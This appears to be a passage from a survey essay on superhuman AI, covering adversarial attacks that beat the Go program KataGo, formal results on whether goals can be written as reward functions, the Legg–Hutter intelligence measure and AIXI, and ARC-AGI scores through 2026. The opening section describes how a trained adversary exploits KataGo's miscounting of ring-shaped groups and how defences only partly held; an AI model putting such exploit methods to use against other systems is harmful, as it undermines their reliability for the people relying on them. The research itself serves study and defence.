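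People could copy the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the positions involved rarely come up in human games, but a player who knows the strategy can create them reliably.

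Wu has a plausible explanation. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, so it may count the empty points around a group by adding them up from stone to stone. On a ring, the count could include the same points twice, which would make the group look safer than it is. Large rings matter in perhaps fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did almost nothing to train the network to count in a better way.

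### The defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can pass information directly between points that aren't neighbours. The new program won two out of three games against professionals. New attackers beat the programs using each of the three defences.

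| Defence | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. A human player can easily handle all the variations, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the whole explanation, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An agent that only meets opponents that play as it does may never see the positions it misunderstands.

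The defences partly worked. Against KataGo after nine rounds, one fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Blocking any particular attack took little effort compared with finding it, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe.

### What is left of "superhuman"

KataGo still beats the best professionals when they play ordinary Go, and the adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs. Wu said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of experiments, now prefers the phrase "typically superhuman".

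One could also object that the contest was unfair, because nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion. A champion tested that way might have blind spots too. A person would also notice the mistake after losing a ring of stones once or twice, while KataGo repeats it in the next game. But the objection doesn't explain why KataGo makes such an elementary mistake. Beginners can learn to avoid it in minutes, and KataGo had played vastly more Go than any human.

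Superhuman play is still evidence that machines can exceed human skill, but winning almost every normal game does not prove that a program has learned everything a good human player understands. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 below the 99th-percentile level partly because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. By that standard, KataGo's place in the superhuman row is debatable. The problem could be worse for a general system, since unusual situations are far more common in ordinary life than on a Go board, though Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

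In the ring attack, losing the ring lost KataGo the game, and the win-or-lose reward scored that correctly. But even a perfect reward can only correct mistakes that come up in training, and self-play produced too few such games for KataGo to learn anything about them.

### Beyond games

In 2017, anyone arguing from Go to general AI had to generalize from a board game to everything else. That gap is now much smaller. Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) describes AlphaGo as the first rumblings of what has since arrived, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. General models that can also write code and discuss history now produce new mathematics, so it is no longer plausible that machines can outdo people only in games.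 However, a computer can check a proof exactly, as it can a finished game of Go, and the harder cases are tasks for which nobody knows how to write such a check.

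## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

A suitable reward might exist for a task even if nobody knows how to write it down. Sutton's reward hypothesis, that every goal "can be well thought of" as maximising expected total reward, implies that such a reward always exists, but its wording is too vague to prove or refute. Bowling and colleagues defined each phrase and proved which goals can be expressed as rewards. Whether a goal can be depends mostly on how much of the past the reward may take into account.

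### Goals as rankings of histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the complete sequence of what the agent observed and did. Since the world involves chance, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of a good dinner and a 10% chance of a burnt one. Following a policy in a particular environment produces such a gamble. One policy is better than another if, from some moment on, it always gives the better gamble.

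In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good | Valuing justice and mercy with no view on how they compare |
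| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C | Driving as fast as possible while keeping the average number of accidents under a limit |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of disaster, however small, for any benefit |

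If a ranking satisfies all four conditions, there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and one gamble ranks above another exactly when its average utility is higher. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### A reward with perfect memory

A utility scores a whole history, while a reward arrives step by step. To turn one into the other, pay the agent the change in utility at each step:

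r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the newest step (an observation and an action), and h·t is the history with that step added. When the rewards are summed over a whole history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus a constant. An agent that maximises expected total reward therefore maximises expected utility. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) splits the reward for a whole trajectory into per-step rewards in the same way.

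Suppose a cooking robot makes a soup that needs exactly one spoonful of salt. The soup is worth 0 unsalted, 1 with one spoonful and −1 with two. The first spoonful therefore earns a reward of 1 − 0 = 1, and the second earns −1 − 1 = −2. The action is the same both times, and the soup looks the same on the robot's camera because salt dissolves, so the two situations can only be distinguished by a record of the past.

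The four axioms therefore imply the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues regard this version as trivial because computing such a reward can require remembering the entire history, which no real agent or observer can do. Such a reward is also hard to learn from because an agent rarely meets the same long history twice. The corridor example avoided both problems by using a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

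### The fifth axiom

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same opening step t comes before two different continuations, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. An opening step may shrink the gap between two continuations, or close it entirely, but it may never reverse their order.

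The axiom is stated only in terms of preferences. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ) and B otherwise, and the second gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ) and A otherwise. When γ is 1, either gamble has an even chance of including step t, and the agent must not care whether the step delays A or B.

The soup example violates this axiom. When the pot has no salt, adding a spoonful is better than adding none by 1 − 0 = 1. When the first step has already added a spoonful, adding another is worse than adding none by 2, so γ would have to be −2.

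According to the Markov Reward Theorem, a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest step, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and gambles rank by their average utility. The proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, then take A to be any history h and B to be the empty history. The fifth axiom becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(h). Calling u(t) the reward for step t gives the formula. In the other direction, if the formula holds, u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) whatever A is, so it has the same value for B, and rearranging gives back the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

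Applying the formula repeatedly gives the usual discounted return, except that the discount γ may vary. The discount follows from the preferences, so the designer doesn't choose it separately. If one biscuit is worth 1 and two in a row are worth 1.9, then γ is 0.9.

Given the full ranking of histories, the theorem fixes the reward up to a choice of unit. If only the best policy matters, many different rewards work. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a reward for beating the previous day's time. The runner must also add a matching penalty for slowing down. Otherwise the best plan is to alternate between slower and faster runs, collecting the bonus after each faster one.

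### The task "act differently in the two states"

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) approached the question from behaviour instead of histories. They defined three kinds of task in an environment with finitely many states. The first is a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn more reward than every policy outside the set. The second is an ordering of policies, which might put some at the top, some at the bottom and leave the rest open. The third is an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty". For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

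The main example has two states and two actions, like a robot that moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall and plays either jazz or opera on each visit. Its owner wants different music in the two rooms but doesn't mind which room gets which. If the robot's choice depends only on the room it is in, it has four possible policies, and two of them are acceptable.

A Markov reward for this robot consists of four numbers: a for jazz in the kitchen, b for opera in the kitchen, c for jazz in the hall and d for opera in the hall. Starting from the kitchen, a robot that plays jazz there and opera in the hall has a return of

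a + γd + γ²a + γ³d + … = (a + γd) / (1 − γ²)

The other returns have the same form. The table leaves out the shared factor 1/(1 − γ²), and its last column gives an example with a = d = 1, b = c = 0 and γ = 0.9.

| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Opera | Yes | a + γd | 1.9 |
| Opera | Jazz | Yes | b + γc | 0 |
| Jazz | Jazz | No | a + γc | 1 |
| Opera | Opera | No | b + γd | 0.9 |

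The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy scored higher than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum, so no choice of a, b, c and d can achieve this. If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest score, the unacceptable ones must tie with them, since both pairs have the same sum and no policy can exceed the maximum.

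Abel and colleagues report that changing the discount factor, or the way actions move the agent between states, doesn't help. The task also breaks the fifth axiom, because the first step reverses the preference for the second. Opera is better in the hall after jazz in the kitchen, and jazz is better after opera.

Adding a small amount of memory to the state fixes this. The state only needs to include the music the robot played on its previous visit, not its whole history. The reward is 1 whenever the new music is different and 0 otherwise. This reward is Markov in the enlarged state because the latest step now includes the previous music. On the first visit the reward is 0, since there is no earlier music to compare. With γ at 0.9, both acceptable policies have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both unacceptable ones have a return of 0.

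The owner could get what they want without this repair by rewarding jazz in the kitchen and opera in the hall, as in the table's last column. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal, as long as that policy picks a definite action in each state. But they argue that training rarely finds the best policy in complicated environments, so a reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Playing opera in the kitchen and jazz in the hall is perfectly good behaviour, but the example reward gives it 0, which is lower than the score for playing jazz everywhere.

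### How often Markov rewards fail

The same difficulty affects a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, when any of the four directions will do. Abel and colleagues also describe a different failure, in which the task requires a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the reward hypothesis, because the two policies produce identical histories and, under their definition of a goal, neither policy can be better than the other.

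When a suitable Markov reward exists, an efficient algorithm can find it. For each policy, Abel and colleagues compute how often it will take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these numbers. The requirement that one policy have a higher return than another is then a linear inequality, and standard software either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

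"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" tests the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting tested, some of these tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be odder than the ones people care about, so the experiments don't give a failure rate for real goals, but they do show that the music example is not a rare exception.

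### Several objectives

People usually want several things at once, and it seems doubtful that one number can represent them all. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to Silver and colleagues, who had claimed that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. The paper accepts that claim but points out that weighted sums can never select some reasonable compromises.

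Suppose a driverless taxi has three possible policies. A fast one scores 10 for punctuality and 0 for saving energy, a slow one scores 0 and 10, and a balanced one scores 4 and 4. If punctuality has weight w and saving energy has weight 1 − w, the fast policy gets 10w in total, the slow one gets 10 − 10w, and the balanced one gets 4. For any w, either the fast policy or the slow one gets at least 5, so no choice of w gives the balanced policy the highest score, even if the taxi company wants it.

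Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent has several Markov rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the intended ranking of policies only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the policies' scores on those rewards. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes judging a policy by its worst score, counting how many targets it meets, and maximising one score while keeping another above a limit.

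Whether this refutes the reward hypothesis depends on what the scores describe. If they are long-run averages, the company could toss a coin each morning to choose between the fast policy and the slow one. It would average 5 on both scores, which is better than the balanced policy's 4 and 4. A company that still prefers the balanced policy must care about how each day goes, not only about averages. It could value each day at the lower of its two scores, so that a balanced day is worth 4 and a fast or slow day is worth 0. This is an ordinary utility function over histories, and it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A single reward function can express it if the state includes running totals of both scores.

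Ranking policies by the lower of their two averages, by contrast, violates independence. The fast and slow policies would both be worth 0 and a coin toss between them would be worth 5, but independence does not allow a gamble between two equally good options to be better than either. A limit on an average can violate independence too. A reckless policy may break the company's accident limit when used alone, but be attractive when mixed with enough careful driving to bring the average down. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always qualify as goals under their definitions. This protects the hypothesis by narrowing the word "goal" to exclude some accident limits that a regulator would consider goals.

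Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable. If the taxi company suddenly cares twice as much about energy, an agent that has seen both scores may already have learned what to do, whereas one that has seen only the combined score has no basis for adjusting. This is a good reason to record the scores separately, but it concerns learning and doesn't show that a single number can't express what the company wants at any given time.

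### Safety above everything else

A single number cannot express an absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a condition called Safety First, under which any chance of a particular disaster makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

Suppose a good safe outcome is worth 1, a poor safe outcome is worth 0, and the disaster is worth −M. A gamble that gives the disaster with probability ε and the good outcome otherwise has an expected value of 1 − ε(1 + M). This exceeds the poor outcome's value of 0 whenever ε is smaller than 1/(1 + M). If M is a million, the agent will accept a one-in-two-million risk of disaster to avoid the poor outcome. Raising M lowers the risk the agent will accept, but for any finite M it will still accept some risk.

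Such a priority breaks the continuity axiom. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over many steps. Safety First needs only two numbers, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else.

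They also prove that, in a finite environment with suitable discounting, such problems still have a policy that picks a definite action in each state and is best from every starting point. Problems with limits on averages may have no such policy, and their best policies may need to choose actions at random.

Few people hold priorities this strict. If every trip carries some risk of a crash, a taxi that always puts safety first will never drive. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment.

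### Values that cannot be compared

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions the completeness axiom. It draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks whether values such as happiness and justice can be measured on any common scale. Concrete experiences, such as walking on the beach and eating breakfast, may also lack one.

Treating such things as equally good does not solve the problem. If the walk and the breakfast were equally good, adding a slightly better coffee would make the breakfast better. Someone who finds them incomparable may be no closer to a decision with the better coffee. But every reward function gives each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

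The best reply is that an agent has to act even when its designer has not ranked all the options. The designer can state the comparisons they are sure of and accept any reward that agrees with them, much as the policy orderings in the 2021 work could leave some pairs unranked. The reward will then rank the remaining options in a way the designer never endorsed. This is harmless when the choice is between a walk and a breakfast, but less so when a court must weigh justice against mercy. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want people who write rewards to know what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not recommend giving up rewards.

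*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem given its assumptions, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense from pursuing an objective.

### Risk

An ordinary reinforcement learner is neutral about risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns a reward of 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so the learner takes it, although many people would choose the certain 5.

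Economists usually fix this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. If the agent values a total at its square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can produce this change. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, the returns of two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable histories in the same order can differ only in zero point and unit, whereas taking square roots keeps the order but changes the relative spacing.

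Memory helps again, because if the state includes the total so far, the reward can be the increase in the square root of that total. The first 5 points then earn 2.24, and the next 5 earn only 0.93. Skalse and Abate note a similar exception: their result can fail in tree-shaped environments, where each state can have only one past. They object that using this exception requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Keeping a running total doesn't require that knowledge, so this part of the objection applies to rewards without memory but not to the broader hypothesis.

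Some attitudes to risk can't be written as a reward function even if the agent has memory. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a guaranteed million and a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the guaranteed million. They then choose between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the chance of five million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so by independence the preference should stay the same. No utility function over amounts of money fits both answers.

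Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind that people's behaviour can differ from the goals they would express. The reply works if people regard their answers as a mistake once they see the pattern. But some people stand by both answers, and the theorem doesn't provide a reward function for their goals.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate identify another group of tasks, which they call modal, that depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. For example, an agent might be instructed to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does.

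Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner could be in either of two flats that look identical, but in one a door locks behind the robot. Going through the door should reduce its reward in that flat but not in the other. Up to that moment the robot has seen and done exactly the same things in both flats, so even a complete record of its past isn't enough to determine the right reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in any one environment, an ordinary reward can reproduce the policy ranking that a modal task requires. No single reward does this in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. Abel and colleagues found the same pattern with their own kinds of task. Several environments may each have a Markov reward that works, while no single reward works in all of them.

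Bowling and colleagues' framework can accommodate some of these tasks, because it allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. A designer with the floor plan and the details of the lock could compute the right reward for each flat. Skalse and Abate answer that this defeats the purpose, since people use reinforcement learning largely for environments they cannot describe in advance. They point to specialised algorithms that handle certain modal tasks, including methods for avoiding unwanted side effects. This is a more serious practical problem than the music example, because the instruction is clear to a person.

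Other formal languages can express some goals that Markov rewards cannot. Abel and Ho list eleven and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. One of the eight is temporal logic, which can state conditions about the order of events. Markov rewards remain popular partly because they are easy to compute with.

### A reward that exists but that nobody can write

For goals that satisfy the axioms, Bowling and colleagues give a procedure that constructs the reward. It sorts the possible steps by preference, then finds, for each step, the odds at which a gamble between the best and worst steps would be equally good. The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, but there can be an enormous number of steps. A camera with just 100 black-and-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10³⁰. Somebody would also have to judge all the comparisons consistently.

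Abel and colleagues' algorithm needs a list of acceptable policies. An environment with 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion, and a designer who could pick out the acceptable ones would already know how to do the task. Bowling and colleagues similarly criticise defining goals by behaviour because it leaves the agent little to do beyond carrying out the policy it was given.

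People who design reward functions in practice have to simplify. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts with a list of terms that matter, assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them, and uses people's preferences between examples to narrow down the weights. Any nonlinear effect has to be built into the terms themselves. The procedure can find good weights for the listed terms, but it cannot correct for something important missing from the list.

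As with the household robot, a correct reward may be of little help in finding the behaviour it specifies. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of the video game Zelda, where a reward for finishing the game is easy to state. According to the paper, no known method for breaking the resulting values into parts solves a problem of that size when rewards are rare. The paper calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress and proposes eliminating reward functions. This objection is about how useful rewards are, and it is compatible with everything Bowling and colleagues proved.

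In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that a true reward exists and ask how much information a designer must supply to convey it. If the designer answers 10,000 questions of the form "is this outcome better than that one?", the answers carry at most 10,000 bits about what the designer wants, however they are processed. Marklund et al. prove that, under their assumptions, a written reward based only on outcomes would need impractically many bits before a sufficiently capable agent could safely maximise it.

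## Can general intelligence itself be scored and used as the reward?

A designer who cannot spell out everything people want could try to reward intelligence itself and leave the particular goals for later. That requires a number that rises as an agent becomes more generally intelligent, such as the Legg–Hutter measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

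Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. Each environment has its own rewards, which never total more than 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

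The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that predicts 10 will do better on average when environments are weighted this way.

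### A narrow agent and a broad one

Suppose there are only three environments. The first has two levers, and the same one always gives a reward. In the second, a lever gives a reward only if the agent pulled the other one last time. The third is Go against a fixed opponent. The narrow agent plays perfect Go but pulls levers at random. The broad agent records which actions have earned rewards, given what it did just before, which works well with levers but very badly in Go. The program lengths are invented, and much shorter than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.

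| Environment | K | Weight | V, narrow | V, broad | Narrow agent's points | Broad agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lever pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0625 | 0.1125 |
| Alternate levers | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0156 | 0.0250 |
| Go | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.0791 | 0.1375 |

The broad agent gets a much higher intelligence score even though it loses every game of Go. Legg and Hutter likewise find that a simple table-keeping learner scores higher than Deep Blue.

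AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined a few years earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more likely. After each observation, it shifts its belief towards the environments that predicted that observation, considers every possible future, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as seemingly the first complete theory of an optimal agent in an unknown environment.

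The formula also shows how the score could serve as a reward. If a designer picks an environment at random with probability 2^(−K) and gives the agent that environment's rewards, the agent's expected return is exactly Υ. Ordinary rewards from enough different environments together reward intelligence, so nobody has to invent a special reward for it.

### Three objections, and the replies

No program can compute K for every environment, since that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever. AIXI is incomputable too. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, and that tests can approximate it. They compare it with the definition of randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible pattern, but defining "random" as passing a fixed list of checks would be worse, because someone could build a regular sequence that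 passed them all. A practical test of intelligence could generate environments at random and replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) makes a preliminary attempt to build a test from the definition.

A more damaging problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Suppose the language in the toy example gains one command, so that the single-bit program 1 means Go and every other program is the old one with a 0 in front. The lever games each become one bit longer, while Go shrinks from ten bits to one and gets a weight of 1/2. The narrow agent now scores 0.539 and the broad one 0.069.

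Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the language, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be if the language is unrestricted. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a language that gives it almost the highest possible score. There is also a language that gives a standard AIXI a score close to zero.

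One of their constructions gives a high weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An AIXI agent using those weights will follow the rule as long as doing so yields enough reward, so it never learns whether breaking the rule would really end its rewards. A bad starting assumption is less harmful in pure prediction. The predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes because it sees the actual outcome whatever it guesses, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

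Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural. Even if nobody would choose such languages, a rule for excluding them is hard to find. One could require that short programs translate between the chosen language and a standard one, but somebody would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Legg and Hutter may still be right that switching between ordinary programming languages would change little among very capable agents, though they expect this rather than prove it.

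The third objection matters most for human-level intelligence. Describing Go would take at least hundreds of bits, and describing a family kitchen would take far more, so the measure would give both almost no weight compared with a few tiny lever games. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They consider it a strength that the measure isn't centred on people, which is reasonable for a definition meant to cover any possible machine. But a designer who used the measure to reward a machine meant to do what people do would be rewarding the wrong things.

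*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula still works with a smaller set of environments. The designer could choose environments that resemble human life and weight them by importance. But somebody must decide what belongs in the set, and the result is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a score.

### Counting what the agent already knew

Leike and Hutter prove that an ordinary program can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of consequence, since they don't care whether a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic list of answers. They also leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence, so a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because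 its brain was smaller.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in 2019, defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so prior knowledge and practice count against the score. Suppose two students get full marks in a Spanish exam, but one grew up in Madrid and the other started learning last month. They have the same skill, but by Chollet's definition the second has shown far more intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

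Both definitions give higher scores to agents that learn quickly. Legg and Hutter's does so because a fast learner starts collecting reward sooner. The difference is that Chollet's definition lowers an agent's score for the knowledge it started with, which Legg and Hutter's does not take into account.

That charge matters because developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed list of tasks by adding training data. Suppose a test draws on 1,000 kinds of puzzle. A developer who trains a system on 950 of them can reach 95%, even if the system could never work out a new kind by itself. Another system might get the same score by reasoning out each puzzle from scratch. Legg and Hutter raise the same worry about IQ tests, which rely on the assumption that the test taker isn't just a bundle of algorithms for common IQ questions. That is safe to assume of a person, but a machine built that way might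 get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else.

### ARC-AGI, 2019 to 2026

Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to resist this. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Solvers need only basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and official scoring uses puzzles that developers have not seen. Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle in version 1 and about 300 seconds in version 2.

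Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. If a good human player finishes a level in h actions on a first attempt and the AI takes a actions, the AI scores (h/a)² for the level, with a cap for unusually fast solutions. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that finishes three levels out of five can score at most 40% for that game.

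This rule puts half of Chollet's definition into practice. It penalizes the agent for every action it uses to learn the new game, but not for what it learned in training. The Foundation instead tries to make earlier learning useless by keeping most of the games private and making those unlike the public ones.

The test setup greatly affects the scores. Entries to the annual ARC Prize contest run offline on limited hardware. For commercial models, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The contest results and latest model scores for December 2026 come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

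| Date | Version | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Contest winner | Contest, private puzzles | about 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best contest result | Contest, private puzzles | 53.5% |
| 2025 | 2 | NVARC (contest winner) | Contest, private puzzles | 24% |
| Dec 2026 | 2 | Yi-Chia Chen (contest winner) | Contest, private puzzles | 91.25% |
| Mar 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No tools, own replies carried forward | 0.5% |
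| Sept 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| Sept 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| Nov 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| Nov 2026 | 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 81.2% |
| Dec 2026 | 3 | Tufa Labs (contest winner) | Contest, private games | 72.56% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the test. Memory explains part of the change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. People remember what they were thinking, so these settings arguably make the comparison with human players fairer. ARC Prize nevertheless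 believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to keep needing much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. People are still more efficient by other measures, including cost. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game solved.

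### Did beating the test show general ability?

The Foundation itself believes that leading models overfitted the first two versions, meaning that training covered the space of possible puzzles so densely that little was left to work out. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning that succeeded, and repeat this millions of times. Keeping the private puzzles secret does not prevent this, because they are too similar to the public ones. As evidence, the Foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the puzzle was given as a grid of numbers. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model's training included ARC puzzles, but not how much they raised its score.

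Systems too narrow to hold a conversation can also get respectable scores on ARC-AGI. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half and got 44% on the public puzzles of version 1, but only 7% on version 2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that fit the examples, and it solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles in about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

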